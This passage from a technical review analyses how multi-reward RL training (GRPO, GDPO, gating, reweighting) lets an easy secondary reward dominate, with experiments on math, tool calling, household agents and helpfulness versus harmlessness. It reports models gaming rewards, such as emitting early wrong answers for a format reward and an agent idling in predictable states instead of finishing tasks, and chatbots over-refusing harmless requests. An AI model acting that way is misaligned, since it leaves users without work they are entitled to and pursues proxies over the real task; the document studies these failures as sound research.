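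Conflict between the objectives can also prolong the lead. Schaul and colleagues worked this out for a policy that faces two situations and must choose a different action in each. The policy has some parameters for each situation and one that both share, and moving the shared parameter to help in one situation hurts in the other. If $p_1$ and $p_2$ are the success rates and $f_i = p_i(1-p_i)$, the first rate changes at a speed of

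$$\dot p_1 = 2f_1^2 - f_1 f_2$$

The first term is the policy's gain from learning about its own situation, and the second is its loss through the shared parameter. When $f_2$ is more than twice $f_1$, the first success rate falls. Schaul and colleagues call this region winner-take-all because only one objective improves there.

Success rates of 2% and 50% are well inside such a region, since 0.25 is far more than twice 0.0196. If their equations start from those values, the weaker success rate falls to about 0.3% and begins to recover only after the stronger one has passed 99%. Both rates eventually approach 100%, the system's only stable end point. The points where one rate is 100% and the other is zero are saddle points, which training approaches, stays near for a while and then leaves.

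That recovery assumes averages over unlimited samples. With groups of eight attempts, a 0.3% success rate gives at least one correct answer in only about 2% of groups, so a training run with a fixed budget could easily end during the plateau. Schaul and colleagues also found that plateaus were more likely when the starting success rates were further apart. With eight competing components, the policy tended to learn the later ones one at a time, and the time needed to escape each successive plateau grew exponentially.

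They called the combination of conflict and self-generated data "ray interference". Removing either one eliminated the interference in their simulations. Training separate networks removed the conflict, while supervised learning or random exploration stopped future data from depending on current performance. They acknowledge that deep reinforcement learning often shows no plateaus, perhaps because learning one skill helps with another or because common training techniques already reduce the interference.

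*Gradient starvation* is a related idea from supervised learning. *On the Learning Dynamics of Deep Neural Networks* (2018) introduced the term for a process in which frequent features slow a network's learning of rare ones. *Gradient Starvation* (2020) gives a simple example in which a network had to separate two classes of points. When the points were shifted slightly so that horizontal position alone could separate them, the network learned only that feature, and neither longer training nor several standard remedies made it use the other feature. Once a network can classify an example correctly with one feature, that example produces almost no error from which to learn a second.

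This result does not carry over directly to separately scored objectives. Good format earns nothing on the correctness reward, so the model still has an incentive to become correct. The result applies more closely to a single reward that the model can satisfy in two ways. If a reward model gives high scores to answers that merely look careful, a language model that learns to produce them may gain little more from actually being careful. Adding a separate reward for accuracy would help, provided the scorer can distinguish accurate answers from those that only look careful.

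### How GRPO can magnify a small bonus

The theory so far follows the average gradient of the raw rewards. GRPO rescales the rewards within each group, and this can cancel a small weight entirely. For attempt $j$ in a group of $G$ attempts with total rewards $r_1, \dots, r_G$, the advantage is

$$A_j = \frac{r_j - \operatorname{mean}(r_1,\dots,r_G)}{\operatorname{std}(r_1,\dots,r_G)}$$

Suppose a model makes four attempts at a math problem, gets all four wrong and formats one of them properly. A bonus of $b$ for good format gives totals of $b$, 0, 0 and 0. The mean is $b/4$ and the standard deviation is about $0.433b$, so the advantages are

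$$\frac{0.75\,b}{0.433\,b} \approx 1.73 \qquad\text{and}\qquad \frac{-0.25\,b}{0.433\,b} \approx -0.58$$

The size of the bonus cancels out, so the formatted attempt gets an advantage of 1.73 and the others get −0.58 whether the developer sets the bonus at 0.01 or at 1. (Some programs divide by $G-1$ rather than $G$ in the standard deviation, which gives 1.5 and −0.5.) A single correct answer in a group of four would also get 1.73 if the other three attempts failed identically, so GRPO reinforces a wrong but well-formatted answer here as strongly as it would reinforce a correct one.

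The bonus has much less effect in a group that contains a correct answer. With totals of 1, 0.01, 0 and 0, the wrong answer that earned the bonus gets an advantage of −0.56, and the other two get −0.59. But at a 2% success rate, about 92% of groups of four contain no correct answer, and in those groups differences in the bonus determine the whole update.

The cancellation occurs only if all attempts in the group earn the same main reward, whether they all succeed or all fail. The bonus must also differ between attempts, or every advantage is zero. The program must divide by the group's own standard deviation and must not discard groups in which every attempt fails. Most programs add a tiny constant to the denominator to avoid dividing by zero, and the bonus must be much larger than this constant. With a constant of one millionth and a bonus of the same size, the advantage would drop from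 1.73 to 0.52.

Finally, the rest of the reward must not vary much, or the size of the bonus matters again. Suppose one of the other three failures incurs a penalty of 0.1. With a bonus of 0.01, the tidy attempt gets 0.72, the two ordinary failures get 0.50 and the penalized one gets −1.72, so training mostly pushes against the penalized behavior. With a bonus of 1, the tidy attempt gets 1.72 and the other three get negative values.

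*The Dark Room in the Reward Channel* (Wang, 2026) proves this cancellation for agents that work through long tasks. In the paper's main experiments, an agent earned a reward of 10 for completing a household task in a text-based simulation, plus a small reward at each step for improving its prediction of what it would observe next. The prediction rewards could total at most 0.1 per attempt, so they looked too small to matter.

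The program, however, compared individual steps rather than whole attempts. It pooled up to 200 step scores from four attempts, and in a pool that large a single score can lie about 14 standard deviations from the mean. Wang set the coefficient on the prediction reward to 0.01, 0.03 and 0.1 and measured advantages of about 7 to 9, with no trend across that tenfold range. Task success collapsed at all three settings. Removing only the division by the standard deviation restored it to the level reached without the prediction reward.

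Wang concludes that a dense reward is more dangerous if it keeps varying across attempts while the main reward does not. Giving it a small coefficient offers little protection in that phase. A reward that every attempt soon earns in full is safer, because it stops distinguishing one attempt from another.

### Normalizing each reward separately

GDPO, the method that Liu and colleagues propose, reverses the order of the two operations. It first computes an advantage for each reward $k$ and then adds up the results:

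$$A_{k,j} = \frac{r_{k,j} - \operatorname{mean}(r_{k,1},\dots,r_{k,G})}{\operatorname{std}(r_{k,1},\dots,r_{k,G})}, \qquad A_j = \sum_k w_k A_{k,j}$$

A last step rescales the sums across the whole batch, so that updates don't grow as the developer adds rewards.

In the two-attempt example, GRPO gives the same advantages whether the better attempt earns one reward or two. GDPO gives advantages of −0.71 and 0.71 for one reward, and −1.41 and 1.41 for two. These are the values before GDPO's last step, using the standard deviation that divides by $G-1$.

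Adding the rewards first therefore destroys information about how many objectives the better attempt satisfied. It also destroys information about which ones. Suppose one of four attempts is correct but badly formatted, two are wrong but well formatted, and the last is neither. With the standard deviation that divides by $G$, the advantages are:

| Attempt | Total reward | GRPO | GDPO, before the last step |
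|---|---|---|---|
| Correct only | 1 | 0.58 | 0.73 |
| Well formatted only | 1 | 0.58 | 0.42 |
| Well formatted only | 1 | 0.58 | 0.42 |
| Neither | 0 | −1.73 | −1.58 |

GRPO cannot tell the first three apart. GDPO favors the correct answer because correctness was the rarer success in this group.

In *BalCapRLa*, Ye, Saveris and colleagues (2026) prove the same point for rewards that vary continuously, such as scores for the accuracy, completeness and fluency of an image caption. If GRPO adds the scores first, it treats all captions with the same total alike, however differently they earned it. Whether this is a flaw depends on what the developer wants. If the developer really values the total, they should be indifferent between those captions, and GDPO's preference for the rarer success departs from the stated objective.

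GDPO can also lose distinctions between attempts. Liu and colleagues give an example with three attempts, in which the first two earn one reward and the third earns the other. Each attempt's total is 1, so GRPO gives all three an advantage of zero. They write that GDPO would give non-zero advantages. It does for each reward separately, but each attempt's two advantages are exact opposites, so they add up to zero when the rewards are weighted equally.

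Separate normalization removes differences of scale, so a format bonus of 0.01 again becomes an advantage of 1.73 for the one tidy attempt in four, this time even in groups that contain a correct answer. To make format count for less than correctness, the developer must apply the small weight after normalization. But if a whole batch contains no correct answers, the last step will scale format's advantage back up.

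The success rate also still matters. In very large groups, dividing a pass-or-fail reward by its standard deviation replaces the factor $p(1-p)$ with its square root, which narrows the gap between format and correctness from a factor of 12.8 to 3.6. In groups of eight, the gap narrows only to about 9, because most groups contain no correct answer and contribute nothing to learning correctness.

Zheng and colleagues analyze this remaining imbalance. For a pass-or-fail reward, the probability that a group contains both a pass and a failure is

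$$1 - p^G - (1-p)^G$$

With eight attempts, the share of useful groups is 15% for correctness and 99% for format. They show that, under GDPO, the sum of a reward's squared advantages over a batch is proportional to this share. Their method, DARA, gives the reward with the smaller share a larger weight, equal to the square root of the larger share divided by the smaller. In the example, correctness would get a weight of about 2.6.

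The formula also predicts that larger groups will be useful more often. Going from eight attempts to 32 would raise the share of groups useful for correctness from 15% to 48%. Zheng and colleagues tested this by varying the group size from 4 to 32 while holding the total number of responses per step at 2,048. As predicted, larger groups made the format reward useful more often, and the model learned format sooner.

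Late in training, an easy reward's gradient fades more slowly with separate normalization. When the format success rate rises from 50% to 99%, the format gradient under the simple model falls to 4% of what it was. With separate normalization, it falls to about 6% in groups of eight and 20% in very large groups. *Learn What's Left, Not What's Mastered* (Wang et al.) therefore multiplies each reward's weight by $(1-s)^\gamma$, where $s$ is how close the average reward is to its maximum and $\gamma$ controls the strength of the correction.

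Suppose a wrong but tidy answer has an advantage of 1.5 for format and −1 for correctness. With equal weights the total is 0.5, so training reinforces the answer. If format is at 90% of its maximum and correctness is at 20%, setting $\gamma$ to 1 gives them weights of 0.1 and 0.8. The total becomes 0.1 × 1.5 − 0.8 × 1 = −0.65, so training discourages the answer. Wang and colleagues note that their rule does not require the model to keep what it has mastered, so format could get worse again.

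### Earlier work on balancing tasks

Researchers ran into the problem of scale before anyone trained language models this way. It made it hard to train one system to play many video games, because some games award points by the thousand and others one at a time. In *Multi-task Deep Reinforcement Learning with PopArt*, Hessel, Soyer and colleagues (2018) identified three things that determined how strongly each game affected the shared network: the size of its rewards, how often they arrived and how well the system already played.

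The usual remedy was to clip every reward to a small range. But clipping changes the goal, because a system with clipped rewards may learn to collect many small rewards rather than a few large ones. PopArt instead keeps a running mean and standard deviation of the returns in each game and uses them to rescale the updates. Whenever these statistics change, it adjusts the last layer of the network to keep the network's existing predictions the same.

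Hessel and colleagues trained a single system on 57 Atari games and scored it on a scale where 0% is random play and 100% is human performance. With the original rewards, its median score was 0.3% without PopArt and 107.0% with it. With clipped rewards, the median was 59.7% without PopArt and 110.7% with it. Differences in reward scale alone can therefore make a system neglect most of its tasks, and normalization can largely prevent this. Researchers later applied a similar idea within GRPO by normalizing each reward when a single answer receives several. This is harder in one respect, because the same answer may have to be both short and complete, while each Atari move affects only one game.

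Normalization equalizes the influence of the rewards but does nothing about disagreements over which way to move the parameters. *Don't Mix Rewards, Mix Policies* (2026) makes this objection to GDPO, which still combines all the rewards into one advantage before the update. Another line of research computes a separate gradient for each objective and edits the gradients before combining them. Fang, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *ORPG*, list half a dozen such methods. In PCGrad, from 2020, two gradients $g_1$ and $g_2$ conflict if their dot product is negative. The method then removes from each the part that opposes the other:

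$$\tilde g_1 = g_1 - \frac{g_1 \cdot g_2}{\lVert g_2\rVert^2}\, g_2$$

with the same rule for $g_2$. Take $g_1 = (1, 0)$ and $g_2 = (-1, 1)$. Their plain sum is (0, 1), which improves the second objective and leaves the first where it was. PCGrad changes them to (0.5, 0.5) and (0, 1), and the new sum of (0.5, 1.5) improves the first objective as well, with no loss of immediate progress on the second.

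Later comparisons cast doubt on whether such methods were worth the extra computation. *In Defense of the Unitary Scalarization for Deep Multi-Task Learning* (Kurin, De Palma and colleagues, 2022) found that simply adding the objectives, along with standard regularization, matched or beat the more complex methods on common benchmarks. *Do Current Multi-Task Optimization Methods in Deep Learning Even Help?* (Xin, Ghorbani and colleagues, 2022) found that weighted sums with well-tuned weights performed as well as the complex methods. Both studies predate the current work on GRPO with several rewards, so they don't settle the matter for language models.

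Fang and colleagues report better results for a newer method that also adjusts gradients that agree in direction but differ greatly in size. PCGrad leaves such pairs unchanged, even when the larger gradient dominates the update. In their experiments on helpfulness and safety, this adjustment contributed more than resolving conflicts did, which suggests that unequal gradient size was the larger problem there. On math problems, their model averaged 66.7% accuracy, compared with 60.7% for GRPO. Its answers were also longer, averaging 2,554 tokens against 1,568, so some of the gain may come from trading brevity for accuracy rather than from a better way of improving both.

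## Experiments with rewards a program can check

Math, coding and web search tasks suit controlled experiments because a program can score every attempt. Researchers can change one reward or one formula and measure the effect on each objective. In the experiments below, neglected objectives sometimes recovered fully, but in one case success fell to zero and stayed there.

### Correctness and brevity in math training

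Liu and colleagues trained three models, with 1.5, 4 and 7 billion parameters, for 500 steps on competition-level math problems. Each answer earned one point if it was correct and one point if it stayed within 4,000 tokens. In the smallest model, the early dip in correctness described in the first section occurred with both GRPO and GDPO, their own method. Correctness then rose until the end of training with GDPO, but with GRPO it recovered less and began to fall again after about step 400, while the longest answers in each batch became much longer.

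The clearest costs appeared on AIME 2024, a difficult high-school competition. The "over limit" rows give the share of answers longer than 4,000 tokens.

| Model | Measure | Before training | GRPO | GDPO |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.5 billion | Correct | 29.8% | 23.1% | 29.4% |
| | Over limit | 91.5% | 10.8% | 6.5% |
| 4 billion | Correct | 63.7% | 54.6% | 56.9% |
| | Over limit | 71.3% | 2.5% | 0.1% |
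| 7 billion | Correct | 55.4% | 50.2% | 53.1% |
| | Over limit | 85.6% | 2.1% | 0.2% |

One objective dominated only temporarily in the smallest model trained with GDPO, since the model ended almost as accurate on AIME as it had started, with far shorter answers.

With GRPO, the same model lost 6.7 points of accuracy. The loss was avoidable, because GDPO produced a version that was both more accurate and more often within the limit. This result fits the definition of lasting neglect, but only on the hardest problems. GRPO left the model's average accuracy across Liu and colleagues' five math tests almost unchanged (51.7% before and 51.8% after), while GDPO raised it to 55.0%.

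The two larger models lost accuracy on AIME with both methods, though none of the results is close to a collapse. GDPO's losses of 2.3 and 6.8 points look like an intended trade-off, since the developers gave brevity the same weight as correctness and brevity improved greatly. GRPO lost two to three points more than GDPO and exceeded the length limit more often, so the extra loss was avoidable.

The differences between the methods are small for a test with only 30 problems, each worth 3.3 points. Liu and colleagues, mostly at NVIDIA, sampled 16 answers to each problem but don't say how many training runs the math results come from.

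### What changing the weight did

If correctness matters more than brevity, the obvious fix is to lower the weight on length. Liu and colleagues tried this with the 7-billion-parameter model. They also tried a gated reward, which pays the length point only if the answer is correct. Each cell gives AIME accuracy, then the share of answers over the limit:

| Length weight | GRPO | GDPO | GRPO, gated | GDPO, gated |
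|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 50.2%, 2.1% | 53.1%, 0.2% | 53.3%, 29.2% | 57.7%, 12.3% |
| 0.75 | 51.2%, 2.5% | 54.4%, 1.5% | 55.5%, 38.3% | 56.0%, 31.9% |
| 0.5 | 52.1%, 2.3% | 53.8%, 0.8% | 56.5%, 43.8% | 57.7%, 32.1% |
| 0.25 | 53.3%, 4.9% | 54.7%, 3.9% | 56.8%, 51.2% | 57.7%, 32.8% |

Without the gate, weights of 0.75 and 0.5 barely changed how often the model exceeded the limit. A weight of 0.25 raised the rate, but only to 4.9% and 3.9%. Liu and colleagues conclude that a model tends to maximize a much easier objective unless the difference in weights is large enough to make up for the difference in difficulty.

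The weighted sum itself suggests another explanation for the weak response to the weights. At equal weights, GDPO lost 2.3 points of AIME accuracy and brought another 85.4% of answers within the length limit. This raises the total reward if the length weight is above about 0.03. GRPO lost 5.2 points and brought another 83.5% of answers within the limit, so its break-even weight is about 0.06. Even a weight of 0.25 is well above both, so a perfect optimizer would also have kept nearly all answers short. This calculation is only a rough guide because it uses a test rather than the training problems, but it means that the weak response is not in itself evidence that training failed to follow the weights.

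Accuracy also changed more than length did. With GRPO, AIME accuracy rose at every step as the length weight fell, from 50.2% to 53.3%. Each increase is small enough to be chance, but all are in the direction the developers would have wanted.

The gate had a larger effect because it changes which mistakes pay. With equal weights, the possible totals are:

| Answer | Ordinary length reward | Gated length reward |
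|---|---|---|
| Correct and short | 2 | 2 |
| Correct but long | 1 | 1 |
| Wrong but short | 1 | 0 |
| Wrong and long | 0 | 0 |

Under the ordinary reward, a model that stops early and gets the problem wrong receives as much as one that works at length and gets it right. With the gate, the model that got it wrong receives nothing. Correctness dipped only slightly at the start of gated training, then gradually recovered.

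With GDPO, the gated model neglected neither objective. It answered 57.7% of problems correctly, compared with 55.4% for the untrained model, and exceeded the length limit 12.3% of the time, compared with 85.6%. It exceeded the limit more often than the ungated model, but this is partly by design. Length doesn't affect the gated reward when the answer is wrong, so the model loses no reward by thinking longer about a problem it would otherwise fail.

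With GRPO and equal weights, the gated model was still slightly less accurate on AIME than before training, and Liu and colleagues write that the looser length limit did not lead to meaningful accuracy gains under GRPO. Their results at lower weights are more favorable to GRPO. At a weight of 0.25, the gate raised GRPO's average accuracy over the five tests from 68.8% to 70.6%, close to gated GDPO's 71.2%, and GDPO's remaining advantage was mostly in length.

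They also trained the 7-billion-parameter model to write code with three rewards, for the share of tests passed, for code that ran without errors, and for brevity. The brevity reward counted only if the code passed every test. With both GRPO and GDPO, all three objectives improved substantially on all four coding benchmarks. On CodeContests, GDPO raised the pass rate from 47.3% to 65.6% and cut the share of code with errors from 29.7% to 2.5% and the share of answers over the length limit from 83.0% to 15.8%. Compared with training on the other two rewards alone, adding the reward for error-free code modestly lowered GDPO's pass rate, by amounts ranging from 0.2 points on CodeContests to 3.3 points on Taco.

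### A small, frequent reward that drove success to zero

The most severe collapse occurred in Wang's experiments, introduced in the previous section, in which an agent doing simulated household tasks also earned a small reward at each step for better predictions of what it would observe next. Developers use such rewards because an agent rarely succeeds early in training and so has little to learn from.

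The study has 74 preregistered arms, which are training setups that differ in controlled ways. Wang committed predictions of the results to a public file before the corresponding runs finished. In every household simulation run that kept the prediction reward and GRPO's ordinary normalization, the agent learned to stay where nothing surprising happened. It predicted its next observation with nearly 100% accuracy, used all 50 allowed steps, and completed almost no tasks. The paper's title refers to an old puzzle about why a creature that wants to avoid surprise doesn't retreat to a dark room.

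Wang tested the final version of each agent on 140 household tasks. For the model with 4 billion parameters, the results were:

| Training setup | Tasks completed |
|---|---|
| Task reward only | 42.9% |
| Prediction reward added | 0.7% |
| Prediction reward added and normalized separately | 27.9% |
| Prediction reward added, groups with no success dropped | 40.7% |
| Prediction reward added, no division by the standard deviation | 52.9% |
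| Task reward only, no division by the standard deviation | 57.9% |

Adding the prediction reward also reduced task success from 17.9% to zero in a model with 1.7 billion parameters and from 45.0% to zero in one with 8 billion. Success during training ended at 1% or less across the tenfold range of coefficients that Wang tried, and it collapsed with groups of 4, 8 and 16 attempts.

Removing the division restored the agent's performance, but the prediction reward made no measurable difference. An agent trained with neither the reward nor the division did about as well.

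Training collapsed toward the objective with by far the smaller reward. As the agent sought predictable situations, it succeeded less often. This left more groups in which only the prediction reward varied, and in those groups the division magnified the small differences in that reward.

This feedback explains why the lead did not fade, even though the simple learning model in the previous section predicted it would. The 4-billion-parameter agent improved to 34.4% at step 25, then declined to zero by step 85 and had no more successes to reinforce. Wang gradually reduced the prediction reward to zero in one run and removed the division from another that had already collapsed, and neither recovered. Withdrawing the reward while the agent was still improving prevented the collapse, and that run ended at 40.1%. A developer who waits for clear evidence of neglect may therefore act too late.

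In another arm, Wang replaced the prediction reward with random rewards of matching variance, which the agent could not influence. Success during training fell to 23.4%, compared with 49.5% for the baseline, but it did not collapse. Noise can therefore reduce success considerably, but full collapse seems to require a reward that the agent can earn through its behavior.

The problem also appeared in a simulated online shop. The prediction reward cut success there from 60.4% to 1.0%, and removing the division restored it to 59.4%. Three other training methods that do not divide by each group's own standard deviation avoided the collapse, although two of them ended a few points below their own baselines.

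Training can also collapse for reasons other than normalization. Wang took prediction out of the reward and instead trained the agent directly to write the correct prediction, separately but alongside reinforcement learning. This worked at 4 billion parameters, where three runs completed between 52.1% and 68.6% of tasks. Training on random or shuffled text worked at least as well, so the benefit did not come from learning to predict. At 8 billion parameters, two of three runs fell to zero and the third reached 85.0%.

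The paper is a preprint by a single independent researcher, Wang. Most of the setups that test the mechanism were run only once, all the main results use one family of models, and each run had a quarter of the usual training budget. The collapse is well supported, since it occurred in eleven runs across different model sizes, group sizes and coefficients, but differences of a few points between the healthy setups are not well supported. Wang also reports failed predictions, including that smaller models would collapse earlier. The smallest model did collapse first, but the 8-billion-parameter model collapsed before the one half its size.

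### Why removing the same division had the opposite effect

When Liu and colleagues trained a tool-calling model without dividing by the standard deviation, 0% of its outputs were in the correct format, compared with 76% when they kept the division. The model's accuracy at calling tools barely changed, at 29.3% without the division and 30.2% with it. Wang's result, by contrast, seems to favor removing the division.

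The division makes small differences between attempts count about as much as large ones. In the tool-calling test, correctness ranged from −3 to 3 and format from 0 to 1. Suppose all four attempts in one group make a perfect call, but only one is well formatted. That attempt gets an advantage of 1.73 with the division and 0.75 without it. In another group, two attempts make perfect calls and two make entirely wrong ones, all with the same format. The perfect calls get an advantage of 1 with the division and 3 without it. In this example, removing the division therefore makes format about seven times weaker relative to correctness.

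In both experiments, the division strengthened the objective with the smaller reward. This was useful in the tool-calling test, because the developers wanted correct formatting and the formatting reward did not stop the model from choosing the right tool. In the household simulation, the smaller reward was supposed to help the agent complete tasks, but the easiest way to earn it was to stop trying to complete them.

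How the main objective is scored also matters. A tool call could be partly right, so attempts usually differed in correctness even when none was perfect. A household task was scored only as complete or incomplete, so in many groups every attempt got the same success score. Wang's program also compared individual steps rather than whole attempts, which let a single score stand out far more.

These differences make it hard to recommend either keeping or removing the division in general. Removing it also changes the overall size of the updates, so unstable training may partly explain the tool-calling failure, as Liu and colleagues suggest. A developer could instead check which rewards still vary in groups where the main objective's reward does not, and whether the model can earn those rewards by giving up on the task.

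### Two format rewards with different outcomes

A reward for correct formatting is one of the most common secondary rewards, and two studies from 2026 found opposite effects on correctness. *QuarkMedSearch* describes a model from the Chinese company Alibaba that answers difficult medical questions by searching the web. The model has 30 billion parameters and uses about 3 billion at a time. When Lin, Liang and colleagues (2026) added a format reward to the correctness reward, the format score rose steadily while correctness went up and down with no clear trend. They report that this happened even though format made up only a small part of the total reward.

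They traced the problem to models learning, during training, to force out an answer early, even a wrong one, to collect the format reward. A model can process only a limited amount of text, and a long search may reach that limit before the model has answered.

Their solution was a gated reward that gives 1 for a correct answer in the right format, 0.8 for a correct answer in the wrong format, and 0 for a wrong answer. With it, both scores rose together.

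Guan, Shen and colleagues (2026), in *Learning to Model Optimization Problems from Solver Outcomes*, did not have this problem, even without a gate. They trained a model with 7 billion parameters to turn a problem described in words, such as how many golf carts a course needs, into a program for mathematical optimization software. A correct result earned one point. Proper formatting could earn another point, half for using each of four tags exactly once and half for putting everything in the right order. The format reward rose quickly and leveled off, while correctness kept improving. Average accuracy on five benchmarks rose from 42.3% to 60.5%.

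The gains went beyond formatting. Two mathematics students, with a senior researcher to settle disagreements, examined 516 of the problems and found that the share with no errors rose from 51.6% to 63.4%.

What the model had to do to earn the secondary reward seems to matter more than the size of that reward. The secondary reward was larger in the optimization task, but the medical search model was the one that stalled. In the optimization task, the grading program could only run code that was in the right place, so good formatting helped the model earn the correctness reward. In the medical search task, the surest way to earn the format reward was to stop searching, which made a correct answer less likely.

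The format reward could also influence the search model for longer. Before reinforcement learning, that model finished only 58% to 68% of the questions on two general search benchmarks within its limits. The optimization model soon produced the right tags almost every time, so its attempts then earned nearly the same format reward. The search model's stall fits the pattern of lasting neglect, while the optimization model went through a harmless early phase in which format improved first.

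Both comparisons come from teams evaluating their own training methods. Lin and colleagues show one training curve for each reward and don't say how many times they repeated the experiment. They also don't state how much weight format had in the ungated reward, so the gate may not be the only difference between the two setups. The reinforcement learning stage added only about two percentage points on each of the two general benchmarks, so the main evidence for the gate is the training curves.

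Another experiment by Guan and colleagues shows that the starting point matters. Their model could not write a single working program for COPT, a less common optimization package, so it scored 0% on every benchmark and reinforcement learning on correctness had nothing to reinforce. Training it first on 100 example programs raised its accuracy on one benchmark, OptiBench, to 57.3%, and reinforcement learning then raised it to 62.8%. When a model almost never achieves an objective, training on a few examples can therefore help where changing the reward weights cannot.

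### How a length reward can penalize correct answers

Training can make some correct answers less likely even when a gate ensures that a correct answer always earns more than a wrong one. *Think Twice* (Vollmer, 2026) describes this problem in Metis-1.6, a pair of language models that Vollmer built alone. A reward for brevity penalized long correct solutions when more than two thirds of the attempts in a group were correct.

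The cause is the subtraction of the group's average score. Suppose wrong answers earn 0, correct answers earn $c$ on average, and the longest correct answer earns $m$, which is less than $c$ because of its length. If a share $p$ of the group is correct, the group's average is $pc$, and the longest correct answer is left with

$$m - pc$$

This is negative when

$$p > \frac{m}{c}$$

For instance, if the longest correct answer earns 0.5 and the average correct answer earns 0.75, the threshold is two thirds. In a group of eight with five correct answers, the group average is about 0.47, so the longest correct answer scores 0.03 above average and training reinforces it. With six correct answers, the group average is about 0.56, and the longest correct answer scores 0.06 below average. Dividing by the standard deviation afterward changes the size of the advantage but not its sign.

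In one sense, training is optimizing the reward correctly. When most attempts are already correct, a long correct answer scores below average, so making it less likely raises the expected reward. But the long answer may contain careful reasoning that the model needs for harder problems, and discouraging this reasoning on an easy problem may also weaken it elsewhere.

Vollmer fixed the problem with a "one-line clamp." Such a clamp could, for example, raise any negative advantage of a correct answer to zero. This would end the penalty while still reinforcing short correct answers more strongly than long ones, but training would no longer exactly maximize the stated reward.

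The same calculation applies to the other gated rewards. With Liu and colleagues' gated length reward, a correct answer earns 2 if it is short and 1 if it is long. GRPO then penalizes a long correct answer once more than half of the group's attempts are correct and short, assuming the others are wrong. With a length weight of 0.25, the threshold rises to 80%, which may help explain why gated GRPO became more accurate as the weight fell. With Lin and colleagues' reward, a correct but badly formatted answer falls below the average once more than 80% of the attempts are correct and well formatted. Lin and colleagues removed very easy questions from training, which should make such groups less common.

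Normalizing each reward separately, as GDPO does, does not remove the penalty on long correct answers. For example, a group of eight attempts might have six that are correct and short, one that is correct but long, and one that is wrong. With equal weights and the gated length reward, the long correct answer gets an advantage of −0.90 under GRPO and −1.35 under GDPO before GDPO's last step.

Vollmer reports both the proof and the effect in training. The training evidence comes only from one researcher's project, but the argument does not depend on the models' size or quality. Any method that compares attempts with their average will have such a threshold if correct answers receive different rewards.

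### How well the remedies work

Gating has the most consistent support of the proposed remedies. It improved the 7-billion-parameter model's AIME accuracy with both GRPO and GDPO and at every weight tested, and it ended the stall in the larger medical search model. But the evidence comes from only two projects, and both teams were testing methods they wanted to use or promote.

A gate also has drawbacks. The developer must rank the objectives, and the secondary objective gets no direct signal until the model starts to succeed at the main one. If a model solves 2% of its problems, a gated length reward applies to only those 2%. A gate suits objectives such as brevity, which have little value in a wrong answer, but it would be a poor way to protect an objective that matters even when the main task fails. Guan and colleagues' results show that a gate isn't always necessary.

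The evidence for separate normalization is mixed. The strongest support comes from tool calling, where Liu and colleagues averaged five runs for each method. With a 1.5-billion-parameter model, GDPO reached 32.8% accuracy and 80.7% correct formatting, compared with 30.2% and 76.3% for GRPO. With a 3-billion-parameter model, formatting differed by only 0.6 points. They also found that training occasionally failed to converge without GDPO's last step, which rescales across the whole batch.

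Wang, who was not proposing a method of this kind, tested the same idea and got a less favorable result. Normalizing the prediction reward separately and capping its contribution prevented the complete collapse, but the two runs completed only 27.9% and 32.1% of household tasks, compared with 42.9% and 40.7% for the matching runs without a prediction reward. Separate normalization keeps each reward influential, which helps only if the developer wants the model to pursue each one.

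Saturation-based reweighting goes further by reducing an objective's weight as its average reward nears the maximum, so easy objectives lose influence. Wang and colleagues, a different team, compared their version with GDPO in models with 3 and 7 billion parameters. On math problems, their version improved correctness in 12 of 15 comparisons, by up to 5% on AIME. In separate experiments on adaptive reasoning, accuracy rose on all five benchmarks, by 3.8% on average. On coding problems, the pass rate rose by up to 2.3%. They report that the easier objectives stayed near the levels already reached.

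The main math comparisons used one training run for each setup, so some of the smaller gains could be due to chance. Another comparison used two or three runs for each trained method.

The rule can change the direction of an update even at a low strength. In the previous section's example, a wrong but tidy answer had an advantage of 1.5 for format and −1 for correctness, with format at 90% of its maximum and correctness at 20%. Wang and colleagues derive the exact strength $\gamma$ at which training stops reinforcing such an answer:

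$$\gamma^\star = \frac{\ln(1.5/1)}{\ln(0.8/0.1)} \approx 0.2$$

Above this value, training discourages the answer. This is useful if the format objective is almost solved and the correctness score can still improve.

A faulty score can make the rule err on either point. Wang and colleagues note that the distance to the maximum reward may not match the improvement possible, and they tested how sensitive the method is to corrupted length rewards. If a program mistakenly withholds the length reward from 30% of short answers at random, the average can't rise above 0.7 even when every answer is short. With $\gamma$ set to 1, the formula then leaves the length reward with 30% of its original weight, but it adds only noise to the updates. If the program instead rewards most long answers by mistake, the average will be high from the start, and the rule will reduce the weight on length before the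 model has learned to write short answers.

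## Experiments on helpfulness and harmlessness

A program can check a math answer, but people or reward models have to judge whether a chatbot's answer is helpful or harmful. For most requests the two objectives agree. A clear bread recipe, for example, is both helpful and harmless. But when someone asks for a plan to rob a bank, the answer that best follows the request is also the most harmful one. Other requests are ambiguous, such as asking how a character in a novel could pick a lock, because the same answer could help a writer or a burglar.

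Raters will usually count a refusal as harmless in all three cases. A model can therefore score well on harmlessness by repeating one sentence, "I can't answer that," which it can already write before this training begins. Harmlessness is the easier objective because a helpful answer takes different knowledge for every question. The likely side effect is over-refusal, where the model also declines harmless requests.

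### How harmlessness got ahead

Bai, Jones and colleagues described an early case at Anthropic, the company that develops Claude, in *Training a Helpful and Harmless Assistant with Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2022). They paid crowdworkers to chat with language models, most of which had 52 billion parameters. At each turn, the worker picked one of two responses, and the conversation continued from that response. For helpfulness data, workers asked for help with a task and picked the more helpful and honest response. For harmlessness data, they tried to provoke bad behavior (red-teaming) and picked the more harmful response. The researchers trained one reward model on both kinds of comparison.

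The researchers also trained reward models on only helpfulness data or only harmlessness data, and these did much worse than chance on the other kind. Random guessing would have been right about half the time, so the helpfulness-only model must have learned to score harmful answers higher. It had learned to favor responses that do what the person asked, which in red-teaming conversations are usually the harmful ones.

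Training on a mix of helpfulness and harmlessness data largely resolved the conflict between the two, especially for large models. When Bai and colleagues raised the weight on the harmlessness data from 1 to 10, accuracy on helpfulness fell by 7.4% in a reward model with 13 million parameters but by only 1.5% in one with 52 billion. They suggest that larger models are better at separating reasonable requests from harmful ones, which would let them apply a different standard to each. If so, some of the conflict came from the smaller models' limited ability to tell requests apart. They found no similar conflict after adding a third skill, judging summaries. Large reward models trained on all three kinds of data did as well on each as models trained on that kind alone.

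Even with a good reward model, many of the early chatbots gave the same exaggerated response to anything remotely sensitive, such as recommending therapy to people who expressed any displeasure. To find out why, Bai and colleagues compared the scores of one chatbot's responses with those of the responses in their human comparison data. The chatbot's scores were near the top of the range on red-teaming prompts but in the ordinary part of it on helpfulness prompts. The researchers concluded that training had over-optimized harmlessness and probably under-optimized helpfulness.

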